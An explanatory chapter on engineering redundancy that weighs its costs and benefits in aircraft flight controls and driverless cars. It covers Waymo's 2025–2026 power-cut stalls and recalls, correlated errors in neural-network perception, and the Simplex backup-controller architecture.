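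Experts still have to make the final judgement, deciding how much each piece of evidence adds to the others. At Sizewell B, the primary protection system was originally supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. The assessors had evidence from the development process, intensive testing and computer analysis of the code. But the tests were not statistically representative of real demands, and some of the code was too complex to analyse. The assessors agreed that the evidence supported a claim of only one failure in 1,000 demands. A re-examination of the safety case for the whole plant then found this rate good enough.

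## What does redundancy cost, and when does another unit stop paying?

A redundant unit costs more than its purchase price. Boeing's *Cost and Benefits Design Optimization Model for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control Systems* (1980), a report for NASA, lists the other costs to an airline of adding redundancy to its flight controls: spares, test equipment, training for mechanics and crews, repairs, storage, and extra fuel. The redundancy may also save money, because an aircraft with a redundant unit can often leave on time after a failure.

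### What an extra unit costs

By Boeing's figures, each extra kilogram on a 737-200 flying 3,000 hours a year added about 141 kilograms to its annual fuel use. At an assumed $3 a gallon, carrying a 10-kilogram computer for 20 years would cost about $28,000 in fuel. In an electric car, a computer that draws 200 watts shortens the range by 2.6 per cent if the rest of the car averages 7,500 watts. Each unit also needs its own wiring, and the connectors can fail.

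Maintenance grows with the number of units, since three computers need repairs three times as often as one. Boeing multiplied mechanics' wages by about 2.3 to cover payroll taxes, benefits, time off and support staff. It put the annual cost of stocking spare parts at 10 per cent of their value, not counting the return the airline could have earned on the money tied up in them.

The cost of false alarms is easy to overlook because nothing has broken. If an extra monitor wrongly stops a driverless car once every 10,000 hours, the car will make two needless stops over a 20,000-hour working life. If each stop costs an assumed $300 in recovery and lost fares, the total is $600, which may be more than the monitor's price.

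Redundancy also makes testing harder. Four units that can each be working or failed have 16 possible combinations, and 18 units have 262,144, not counting the order in which they fail. The logic that detects a failure and switches units needs testing in many of these combinations, and it can introduce faults of its own, as it did in the experimental F-16.

### When a spare pays for itself

Boeing compared two versions of a flight computer for a hypothetical fleet that grows to 30 Boeing 767s. Both versions have four groups of units: clocks, processors, memories and input-output ports. In the first, each group has eight units, and all of them must work before the aircraft may leave. In the second, each group has nine, and the aircraft may leave with one failed unit in each group.

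Adding a ninth unit to each group of eight gives the aircraft an eighth more units and cuts urgent repairs by two-thirds. On average, each clock or port fails once in 30,000 hours, and each processor or memory once in 20,000. With eight units per group, something fails every 750 hours, and the airline must repair it before the next flight. With nine, something fails every 667 hours, but the airline has to act only when a group loses a second unit, which happens about every 2,250 hours.

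The table gives Boeing's estimates for 15 years of service, with future costs discounted at 15 per cent a year.

| Cost | Eight units per group | Nine units per group |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment on the aircraft | $1,513,000 | $1,719,000 |
| Buying replaceable spares | $251,000 | $141,000 |
| Storing spares | $241,000 | $136,000 |
| Maintenance labour, materials and overheads | $321,000 | $258,000 |
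| Delays and cancellations | $1,378,000 | $462,000 |

The extra equipment cost $206,000, but the airline needed fewer spares, so total investment rose by about $97,000. The equipment added four pounds to each aircraft, which cost the fleet less than $6,000 in fuel. After tax, the airline gained about $482,000 and recovered its investment in two years.

About 95 per cent of that gain came from fewer delays and cancellations, whose cost is uncertain. Five airlines' estimates of the cost of delaying a 747 for an hour ranged from $85 to $1,420 in 1972 dollars. If delays cost a tenth of what Boeing assumed, the gain would fall to about $69,000.

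The gain also depends on how many units must work before the aircraft may depart. If all nine units in each group had to work, the aircraft would need an urgent repair every 667 hours instead of every 750, and the airline would have paid for extra equipment that caused more delays.

A fly-by-wire design described in *Advanced flight control system study* used the same idea, with spare sensors and computers so that an aircraft could depart safely with some of them broken. In a separate report for NASA with the same title, McGough, Moses and Klafm (1982) calculated how many spares would keep the chance of needing a repair within 1,500 hours to no more than one in ten, and they judged that number reasonable.

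Suppose a function needs four working computers, each failing once in 10,000 hours. With no spare, the chance of an early repair within 1,500 hours is 45 per cent. One running spare lowers it to 14.5 per cent and two lower it to 3.9 per cent, so the aircraft needs two. The spares are there to keep the aircraft on schedule, and they would be just as valuable if four computers were already safe enough.

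### The marginal rule

For safety, the usual economic rule is to add a unit as long as the expected loss it avoids is greater than its cost:

(Pₙ − Pₙ₊₁) × L > C.

Here Pₙ is the probability that a system with n units fails during its life, L is the loss if it fails, and C is the lifetime cost of the next unit, including fuel, maintenance and false alarms.

Take a braking channel with a one in 1,000 chance of failing during the car's life, and assume that losing all braking costs $10 million. If 5 per cent of a channel's failures also strike the other channels, the earlier beta-factor calculation gives these values:

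| Change | Lifetime probability of losing the brakes | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Add a second channel | From 10⁻³ to 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | $9,500 |
| Add a third channel | From 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | $10 |
| Keep two channels and cut shared failures from 5 to 1 per cent | From 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | $400 |

A second channel is worth buying if it costs less than $9,500 over the car's life. A third is worth about $10, less than the price of its wiring. If the third channel cost $500, the loss would have to be about $500 million to justify buying it. Rerouting a cable so that one accident cannot cut both channels would be a better use of the money.

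The $10 figure assumes that every shared cause disables all three channels. If only three in ten of the causes that disable two channels also disabled the third, the third channel would be worth about $360. Data on this proportion are scarce, so the designer may not know whether a $100 channel is worth its price.

Discounting also lowers the value of the second channel. At the 15 per cent a year that Boeing used, avoiding a loss ten years from now is worth only a quarter as much as avoiding it today. If the failures were spread evenly over ten years, the second channel would be worth about $5,100 instead of $9,500. Discounting is normal practice for fuel bills, but it is harder to defend when the loss is a death.

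### Should safety have a price?

If the second channel costs $12,000 over the car's life but avoids only $9,500 of expected loss, it fails the marginal rule. Leaving it out of a fleet of 100,000 cars saves $1.2 billion and causes about 95 more cars to lose their brakes.

One objection to the rule is that the company and its customers save money, while some of the dead may be pedestrians who never agreed to the exchange. Another is that the rule multiplies a very large loss by a very small probability that nobody can measure well. A company that wants to leave out a channel can choose an optimistic probability, and no test will disprove it before the cars are on the road.

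Designers can instead treat safety as a fixed constraint, rejecting every design that misses the safety requirement before comparing the costs of the rest. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) applies this method to driverless cars. Neither a saving nor a change in the assumed prices can make an unsafe design acceptable.

A constraint still involves a trade-off between money and risk, because whoever sets the limit decides how much risk is acceptable, partly by considering what industry can afford. A limit can also force poor purchases. If the braking system's failure probability had to be below 5.05 × 10⁻⁵, two channels would narrowly miss the limit and three would meet it. At $2,000 for the third channel, the manufacturer would be spending about $2 billion per failure avoided. Once a design meets the limit, the manufacturer has no reason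 under the constraint to improve it, even if a $5 part would halve the risk.

The two methods work better together. The constraint protects people from a company's optimistic calculations, and the marginal rule shows which improvements beyond it are worthwhile. The European aircraft rules on hidden failures already combine a numerical limit with a requirement to show that more redundancy would be impractical.

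### Backup hardware in a driverless car

A driverless car needs backups for braking, steering, power and computing. Ferreira and Fallahi model a generic car with 18 main parts: eight sensors, two computers, two data networks, two power paths, and four actuators that steer and brake. Their model shows how much of the car needs duplicating.

They also assign each part an illustrative hardware cost, counting a camera as one unit. A computer costs 8 units, a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) 6, each steering or braking actuator 4, a radar 2.5, a network 2 and a power path 1.5. Duplicating everything except the sensors therefore adds 19.5 units, about two-fifths of which is for the second computer. Integration, validation and maintenance add further costs.

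How the designer connects the duplicates also matters. Suppose each braking channel is a chain of a power path, a computer, a network and a brake actuator, and each part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during some period. Each chain then has about a 4 in 1,000 chance of failing, and two separate chains have about a 16 in a million chance of both failing. If every part can work with either copy of the next one, the car loses its brakes only when both copies of the same part fail, and the chance falls to 4 in a million.

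Those cross-connections need more wiring and switches, and faults can spread through them. A short circuit in one power path could bring down both computers if the isolation between them failed. If that happened more than about 12 times in a million, the car would be safer with two separate chains.

### Full duplication and cheaper arrangements

In the k-out-of-n designs described earlier, also called M-out-of-N, the choice of the two numbers determines which mistakes the system guards against. Suppose each of several monitors misses one real fault in 1,000 and, on one trip in 1,000, orders an emergency stop for no reason. If their mistakes are independent, the results are roughly these:

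| What triggers a stop | Missed faults per million real faults | False stops per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| The only monitor | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two monitors | 1 | 2,000 |
| Both of two monitors | 2,000 | 1 |
| Any two of three | 3 | 3 |
| Any two of four | 0.004 | 6 |

Two monitors can almost eliminate either missed faults or false stops, but they double the other. Three greatly reduce both. If monitors failed independently, a fourth would reduce missed faults almost a thousandfold while doubling false stops. In practice, failures with a shared cause would far outnumber the few missed faults that this calculation predicts. Whether the fourth monitor is worth adding therefore depends mostly on how independent it is of the others.

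Comparisons of sensor and controller layouts against the targets in ISO 26262 have found that four-channel layouts can be suitable. They also suggest that dividing the work between two control units takes more development effort than using one. Designers have to weigh the effort saved by sharing a unit against the loss of both channels if that unit breaks.

A backup can do other work until it is needed. Heinrich, Plinke and Braasch, in *Reliability-based safeguarding of automated traffic systems*, propose ranking a car's functions by importance and shutting down the least important when hardware fails. If the computer that drives the car failed, its software could move to the entertainment computer, so the car would keep driving but passengers would lose their music. This saves the price of a dedicated spare, but the entertainment computer must then have enough processing power, a connection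 to the brakes and steering, and protection against faults in less carefully tested software.

Heinrich and colleagues also simulated a design with two control units, each running two copies of the driving software. In the simulation, crashed software could restart, but broken hardware stayed broken until a workshop visit. Over 12 months, the system was available 99.8 per cent of the time, and 99.7 per cent of the time it also had a working second component to check the first.

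The chance of getting through the year without losing the function was only about 86 per cent, so in a fleet of 1,000 such cars, about 140 would lose it at least once. A failure fixed by a quick restart barely lowers availability, but a car on an expressway may crash before its software is running again. A company that bought redundancy to reach 99.8 per cent availability could therefore be paying to improve the wrong measure.

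Unequal redundancy saves money by making the backup less capable than the main channel. The backup computer might be able to follow the lane, avoid obstacles and park, but not plan a route across a city. Different sensors can also partly replace one another. If a camera fails, a radar can still measure an approaching car's speed well, but it cannot detect lane markings. The capabilities the backup needs depend on what the car is supposed to do after a fault.

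### Driving on or only stopping

Ferreira and Fallahi made that decision part of the design. After a fault, their car can keep driving with reduced performance or make a controlled stop. To keep driving, it must retain at least 70 per cent of its normal ability to perceive and 90 per cent of its normal ability to control its movement. To stop, it needs only 50 and 80 per cent, respectively.

At first, the car was meant to keep driving after any sensor fault. It had enough sensing overall, but in six cases it failed the requirements for particular directions. The worst was losing all radar in fog, which left about 57 per cent of its ability to judge the speed of objects ahead. That was too little to keep driving but enough for a controlled stop.

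Ferreira and Fallahi tried all 32 ways of deciding which of five kinds of sensor fault should make the car stop: loss of cameras, loss of lidar, loss of radar, misalignment and dirt. Only four made the original hardware acceptable, and in all four the car stopped if it lost its cameras, its lidar or its radar. Whether the hardware was sufficient therefore depended on what the car had to do after a fault.

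They then looked for parts to remove. The car could do without only one of the 18, the rear camera, and only under two of those four policies. No pair of parts could be removed. Reorienting sensors, or giving one sensor part of another's job, allowed many more options. Of 192 combinations in which one sensor took over from another of the same type, 130 met the requirements.

The cheapest acceptable design removed the rear lidar and transferred half of its capability to the front one, which cut the lifetime cost by 5.55 per cent. When Ferreira and Fallahi varied their cost assumptions 5,000 times, the saving was always at least 0.75 per cent, with a median of 4.8 per cent, and depended most on the price of lidar. All the data were synthetic, including the sensor capabilities, the thresholds and the costs, so the result does not show that any real car could do without one of its lidars.

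A car with the cheapest design also had to stop after four of the five kinds of sensor fault, and the cost model left out the towing, lost trips and idle vehicles those stops would cause. If the car's redundant hardware cost $40,000 over its life, the cheapest design would save about $2,200. If each recovery cost $500, five extra stops would cost more than that.

Stopping can also be more dangerous than driving on. Suppose one of a car's two braking channels fails, the other has a failure rate of 500 FIT, and the depot is half an hour away. If the channels fail independently, the chance of losing the second on the way is one in 4 million. If one in 10,000 cars that stop in a live lane is hit hard, driving to the depot is 400 times safer.

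But the first failure may have a cause that will soon disable the other channel too, such as contaminated brake fluid. If that happens before the car reaches the depot in one case out of 100, driving on becomes 100 times more dangerous than stopping. Pulling over at the next safe place avoids most of both risks, provided the car can still find one and steer into it. Ferreira and Fallahi's basic policy allows the car to drive on after losing a computer or a power path, but requires it to stop after a steering or braking actuator fails.

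### The San Francisco power cut

The calculation for one car assumes that the stopped vehicle is an isolated obstacle. But during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, many of Waymo's cars stopped at once while waiting for remote staff to confirm that they could cross intersections with dark signals. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of an intersection, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

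Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so the county transportation authority's figure of more than 1,500 stalled cars probably counts repeat stalls by the same car separately.

The number of emergencies affected was much smaller. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative told California's regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". SFMTA, the city's transport agency, cited three reports of driverless cars directly affecting the fire department's response, but said the city's records could not give a complete picture. Both accounts may be accurate, since three is a small number, but one blocked fire engine can matter more than hundreds of harmless stops.

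The harm also grows faster than the number of stopped cars, because a street network has redundancy of its own. Suppose a fire engine can reach a fire by either of two streets. If stopped cars block each street 1 per cent of the time, independently, both are blocked 0.01 per cent of the time. If a blackout raises both figures to 30 per cent, both streets are blocked 9 per cent of the time, which is 900 times as often. A cost model with a fixed charge of $500 per stop would leave out this effect.

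Waymo responded mainly by sending its whole fleet information about power cuts so that the cars could cross dark signals more decisively. It said the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. The change needed no additional brake, sensor or computer, and it reduced demand on remote staff when they were busiest. It also removed some of the caution the checks provided, so its safety depends on how well the cars judge dark intersections by themselves.

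The company eventually took its cars off the streets, after city officials had urged residents to stay at home. It paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. To park, a car has to find a space, change lanes and steer into it, often through heavy traffic. A car whose backup could only brake in its lane would have become another obstruction.

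The backup also has to work without outside help. The power cut disrupted mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios, and an earthquake could do the same on a larger scale when emergency crews need every open road. A manufacturer that chooses a stop-only design saves money on hardware, but much of the harm falls on ambulance patients and other drivers when its cars block the road. Regulators could require each car to clear the traffic lane by itself after any single fault, without a remote connection. Manufacturers would then compare costs only among designs that can reach the kerb.

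## What changes when the redundant part is a neural network?

A driverless car uses neural networks to recognise pedestrians, lanes and traffic signs. A network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which developers use software to adjust during training until the network gets most of its example images right. The weights stay fixed while the car drives. Running the same network on a second computer protects the car if a chip fails, but both computers will overlook a pedestrian whom the network has not learned to recognise.

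### Faults in AI chips

A flipped bit in an AI chip is a random hardware fault, as in any other computer. Its effect depends on which bit flips. Suppose the chip holds the value 0.5 as a 32-bit floating-point number. Flipping the last bit changes the value by about 0.00000006, which makes no practical difference. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes the value to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can dominate everything the network calculates afterwards.

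Because such a value is far outside the normal range, a simple limit on each layer's output can remove it. In *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2021) added such limits to eight networks, including two that steer a car. The networks became 3 to 50 times more resilient to flipped bits, with no loss of accuracy.

Some chips also miscalculate because of a manufacturing defect or ageing. When a chip gives a wrong result without any error signal, engineers call it silent data corruption. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six such cases in 54 days of training a language model on up to 16,384 processors. That is about one per 3.5 million processor-hours, or 280 FIT. The ISO 26262 limit for the most serious hazards is 10 FIT. The two figures are not directly comparable, because most corrupted results would not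 make a car crash and Meta could count only the cases that someone noticed.

A second chip is a good defence against corrupted results. If each chip independently corrupts a result once in 3.5 million hours, the chance that both do so in the same hour is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both chips must add their numbers in the same order, because a different order changes the rounding and would make healthy chips disagree slightly.

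Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how hardware faults affect driving software. Several weeks of random fault injection produced no dangerous behaviour, partly because the software recalculates its plan many times a second and soon replaces a bad value. When they used a probabilistic model to choose which faults to inject and when, they found 561 safety-critical faults in under four hours. Random testing can therefore easily miss dangerous faults because they are rare.

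A second chip in the car cannot detect corruption that happened during training. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared healthy machines with defective ones that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. The errors were mostly small, but they could still cause training to end with different weights. If that happened to a driving network, the company would copy the altered weights to every car, turning a random fault in one data centre into a systematic fault across the fleet.

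### Same image, same mistake

Two fault-free chips with the same weights and the same image produce the same output. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, both chips make that mistake, and comparing their outputs doesn't reveal it. Giving each copy its own camera helps a little, because some mistakes depend on small details of the image, but it helps much less when the training data contained nothing like the object in the road.

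Developers can instead train several networks separately and combine their answers in what is called an ensemble. Each network starts from different random weights and may see the training images in a different order, so it makes some mistakes that the other networks don't, and they can outvote it. Other mistakes are common to all the networks. If no training image shows a person carrying a mattress across a road at night, none of the networks has learned from that example. Labelling errors also affect every network, and a pedestrian only 15 pixels tall is hard for any of them to recognise. Eckhardt and Lee's formula for separately written programs applies here too, because when some inputs are harder than others, networks fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

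*Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared the mistakes of networks and people image by image. Networks with different internal designs were very consistent in which images they got wrong, but the overlap between networks and people was little more than chance would produce. A driverless car therefore lacks the diversity that a human driver watching the road provides, and a second network may not replace it.

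Larger differences in training help more. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) found that two networks' errors became less correlated the more their training methods and data differed. Two networks that each classified about 76.5 per cent of test photographs correctly reached 83.4 per cent together, which reduced errors by about 30 per cent. If their errors had been independent, both networks would have been wrong on only 5.5 per cent of the photographs. Even then, a system could not always tell which network to trust when they disagreed.

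Enlarging the first network may be a better use of computing power than adding a second. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found that a single larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy and its performance on unfamiliar kinds of images. A designer should therefore compare adding a second network with improving the first. These experiments used general photographs, so they do not give the joint error rate for pedestrians on a road.

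### Measuring how often two detectors fail together

Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either of them reports one. If their misses were independent, both would miss one pedestrian in a million. But if the second detector misses 10 per cent of the pedestrians that the first one misses, the joint rate is

0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴,

or one in 10,000. The second detector makes the car ten times better at noticing pedestrians, instead of 1,000 times better.

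To measure the 10 per cent, testers need many pedestrians that the first detector missed. In a test with 100,000 pedestrians, the first detector misses about 100, and the second misses about ten of those. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 10 per cent figure runs from about 5 to 18 per cent. Narrowing it to between 8 and 12 per cent takes about 860 misses by the first detector, and therefore about 860,000 pedestrians.

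Disproving independence takes much less data than confirming it. If the detectors were independent, only 0.1 per cent of the first detector's misses would be joint misses, so the chance of finding two or more among its 100 misses would be about one in 200. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the share is no higher than 0.1 per cent, testers would need at least 3,000 misses by the first detector with no joint misses among them, which would take at least 3 million pedestrians. They would have to repeat the test for darkness, rain and any other condition in which the share might differ.

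Someone also has to find the pedestrians that both detectors missed. If the company labels its test images with a similar network, that network may miss the same pedestrians, in which case the test won't count them. Early experiments on separately written programs had the same weakness.

Testers must count pedestrians rather than images. A camera that takes 30 images a second records the same person 60 times in two seconds. If a detector missed the person in one image out of ten, and each miss were independent, it would miss the person in ten consecutive images only once in 10 billion times. In practice, whatever hides the person in the first image, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge, usually hides them in the next nine.

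### Cameras, radar and lidar

Different types of sensor depend on different physics. A camera records light from the surroundings, a lidar times the reflections of its own laser pulses, and a radar does the same with radio waves.

| Sensor | Darkness | Glare | Heavy rain or fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Loses detail outside the lit area | Bright parts of the image wash out | Drops blur the lens and fog hides distant objects |
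| Lidar | Little effect | Usually little effect | Drops scatter the pulses and shorten the range |
| Radar | No effect | No effect | Small effect |

Radar measures distance and speed well, but its coarse resolution makes it hard to separate a stopped car from the bridge above it. Neither radar nor lidar can detect the colour of a traffic light.

An invented example shows how much the choice of a second sensor can matter. Suppose a camera misses one pedestrian in 10,000 by day and one in 100 at night, and a tenth of the pedestrians appear at night. Assume that the sensors' misses are independent in any one lighting condition. Two such cameras would both miss about one pedestrian in 100,000, almost always at night. If the second sensor is instead a lidar that misses one in 1,000 at any hour, the camera and lidar would both miss about one pedestrian in 900,000.

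Now suppose that lorries throw up heavy spray during 1 per cent of encounters, and that camera and lidar each miss one pedestrian in ten in that spray. Spray then adds 10⁻⁴ to the joint miss rate, about 90 times the rate from all other driving. Adding a radar that misses one pedestrian in 100 in spray would reduce the total about a hundredfold, compared with only about tenfold for another camera or lidar.

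Mud or ice can cover all three types of sensor at once, and a parked van can hide a child from all of them. The sensors may also share a power supply, a clock and a computer, and they often share the software that interprets their data. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle and then as other things. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

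Mobileye, which makes driving systems, tries to avoid this by developing one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. The company argues that validating the two channels separately takes much less data than validating the whole system. Separate sensors make shared failures less likely, but testing each channel alone does not show how often both fail together.

### The camera-only dispute

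Tesla stopped fitting radar to new cars in its main models in 2021 and relies on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that people drive with their eyes and that lidar is expensive and unnecessary. In August 2025, he argued that radar and lidar make a car less safe because it is unclear which sensor to trust when they disagree with the cameras. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, gave an example in 2021 of cars braking needlessly because radar registered a bridge as an obstacle.

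Waymo says it combines sensors for the opposite reason, so that each type can make up for the others' weaknesses in darkness and bad weather. Its sixth-generation design, announced in 2024, reduced the number of cameras from 29 to 13 and lidars from five to four, and kept six radars. Keeping all three types while removing so many cameras suggests that Waymo values an additional type of sensor more than an additional sensor of the same type.

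Musk's objection points to a real drawback. A car that brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle also brakes for every sensor's false alarms. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights and fed false information to the driving software in about half of them. False reports of objects significantly increased the odds of a collision, as did missed objects, blind regions, delays and errors in an object's direction.

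However, the objection does not show that fewer types of sensor are safer overall. Disagreement between cameras and radar is evidence that one of them is wrong, and a car with only cameras lacks that evidence. A car with both can slow down while it gathers more readings, or give radar less weight in places where it often gives false alarms. Removing radar avoids those false alarms, but it also removes the sensor that works best in spray and fog.

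In October 2024, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The cars were using driver-assistance software that requires a person to supervise. The crashes show that poor visibility is a plausible danger for Tesla's design, but not how often a second type of sensor would have prevented a crash. Comparing Tesla's crash rate with Waymo's would not isolate the effect of the sensors, because the two fleets also differ in their software, maps, roads and supervision. A better test would run the same software on recordings of the same roads, with and without some of the sensors.

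### The 2026 Waymo recalls

Waymo's cars have all three types of sensor, and its recalls show which problems the sensors don't solve. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

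Duplicate hardware would almost certainly not have helped, because the sensors had worked. A second computer running the same software would also have slowed the car without stopping it. On the same day, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive in bad weather and changed their maps. It was still developing a permanent remedy in May. The regulator's reply, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), requires an amended report once that remedy is available.

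The second recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter closed motorway lanes and drive through roadworks at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix drove past slip-road closure signs six times in April because they did not recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The filing attributes this behaviour to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both.

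A differently trained network might have recognised the signs in Phoenix, but it might also have had difficulty with them. An independent source, such as a list of planned closures from the road authority, would have been a stronger safeguard because it does not depend on what a camera can see. Waymo improved how it identifies planned closures. In the Bay Area, better recognition would have helped only where recognition failed, and the filing does not give the number of those cases. A better detector would not have helped where the software detected the cones but prioritised another hazard.

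Seven cars made the same error on one day, which also shows how little protection a fleet of copies provides. Each car had its own sensors and computers, but all seven ran the same driving software.

Waymo updated that software, and by 29 June every affected car had the new version. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports from a later filing that the problem returned, with cars entering closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then made another update to reduce the risk, but three more cars drove into a coned-off lane a few days later. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, dates those three entries to 9 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates a three-car entry on US Route 101 to 5 November, and it is unclear whether this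 is the same event.

According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), California barred Waymo from the state's motorways starting 11 November, citing repeated entries into active roadworks. Waymo then stopped driving on motorways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. According to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026), the company had no finished remedy when it announced the recall and reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

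A separate recall on the same day followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer. A second sensor in the same place would probably have been blocked too. One mounted elsewhere on the car might not have been, but the simpler protection is for the car to store the last instruction and wait.

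More sensors or computers of the same kind would probably have prevented none of the 14 events in the two spring filings. A different source of information might have prevented the six in Phoenix and some of the seven in the Bay Area. The remaining event, the flood, required changing what the car does with information it already has.

### Putting a network into a safety calculation

A fault tree needs a probability for each event, so an engineer including a pedestrian detector has to give it a miss rate. Unlike a chip's failure rate, that figure depends heavily on where and when the car drives. The camera in the earlier example misses about one pedestrian in 900 when a tenth of them appear at night. If the company moves its cars to evening work and half the pedestrians appear at night, the same unchanged camera misses one in 200.

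The engineer also needs to know which misses are dangerous. Nascimento and colleagues study this in simulation by altering the information that the recognition software passes to the driving software. Because they don't model what caused each error, their method can compare cars with different sensors. For example, shifting the reported positions of objects by a fixed distance reduced the gap to the nearest vehicle but did not significantly increase collisions. These results measure the danger once an error has occurred, so to calculate a crash rate, the engineer must still estimate how often each error occurs on real roads. The simulations also covered only one kind of junction.

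Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, try to estimate risk while the vehicle is moving. They simulated a convoy in which automated vehicles follow a human-driven leader and a neural network reads speed-limit signs. Their safety model is a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables in which evidence about one changes the probabilities of others. Its inputs include the neural network's reading of the sign, the vehicle's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the sensor readings.

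Another input is a warning that the image may be unreliable. A statistical test measures how far the image's colours lie from those in the training data, then calculates the probability that a difference that large would arise by chance. If the probability is below 1 per cent, the model treats the sign reading as untrustworthy and the vehicle falls back to a simpler form of cruise control.

This assumes that unfamiliar images are the ones the network gets wrong. Often they are, but a network can also misread an ordinary sign or read a strange one correctly. The 1 per cent threshold applies to how unusual the image is, not how likely the answer is to be wrong, so engineers have to relate the two by measuring the error rate on flagged and unflagged images. Suppose the test flags 2.6 per cent of all signs, and the network misreads 20 per cent of those and 0.5 per cent of the others. The network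 then misreads about 1 per cent of signs overall, and nearly half of those mistakes are on signs the test did not flag.

Arshadizadeh and colleagues give a formula that raises a warning if any one of the image's three colour channels is unusual, but they also describe a rule in their explanation that requires all three to be unusual. If the channels varied independently, the first rule would flag about 3 per cent of ordinary images and the second only one in a million. The channels usually vary together, so the real gap is smaller, but an engineer still has to know which rule the vehicle uses.

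The safety model must also include causes of failure that the network shares with whatever checks it. The warning test uses the same image as the network, so neither can detect a sign hidden behind a lorry. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving monitor that predicts collisions from a map built from camera images. That map may leave out the same pedestrian that the driving network missed. Treating the monitor and the network as independent would be the same mistake as multiplying two detectors' miss rates. The model would also need a separate estimate for bad decisions based on correct information. In the April flood, a warning about unfamiliar images might have added nothing, because the car had already detected the water.

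## Can a simple backup protect a system run by a learned controller?

Engineers cannot yet prove that a large neural network will always drive safely, but proving that a car can stop before it reaches an obstacle is much easier. The Simplex architecture therefore lets a capable but unverified controller drive and has a simple, verified one take over while the car can still recover.

### A capable controller and a simple one

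Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, pioneered the design. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while it ran.

A Simplex system has three parts. The high-performance controller does the normal work and may be a neural network. The safe controller does only what safety requires, such as braking. A runtime monitor checks the system many times a second and switches control to the safe controller when necessary.

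*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup controller doesn't have to match the main controller's abilities. A backup that can only brake may be enough, and it shares no learned weights with the main controller.

The US Air Force uses a similar arrangement to protect human pilots. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled it out of the dive, according to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. The system needed a model of only the aircraft and the ground, not of the pilot's behaviour. For the same reason, engineers can replace a neural network without verifying the backup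 again, although the new network may trigger the backup more or less often.

### The latest moment to switch

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no safety rule now from states in which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is in the first group but not the second, because it hasn't hit anything yet but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the system is still in the second group.

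For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the latest switching distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 6 metres for the delay and 25 metres to brake, or 31 metres in all.

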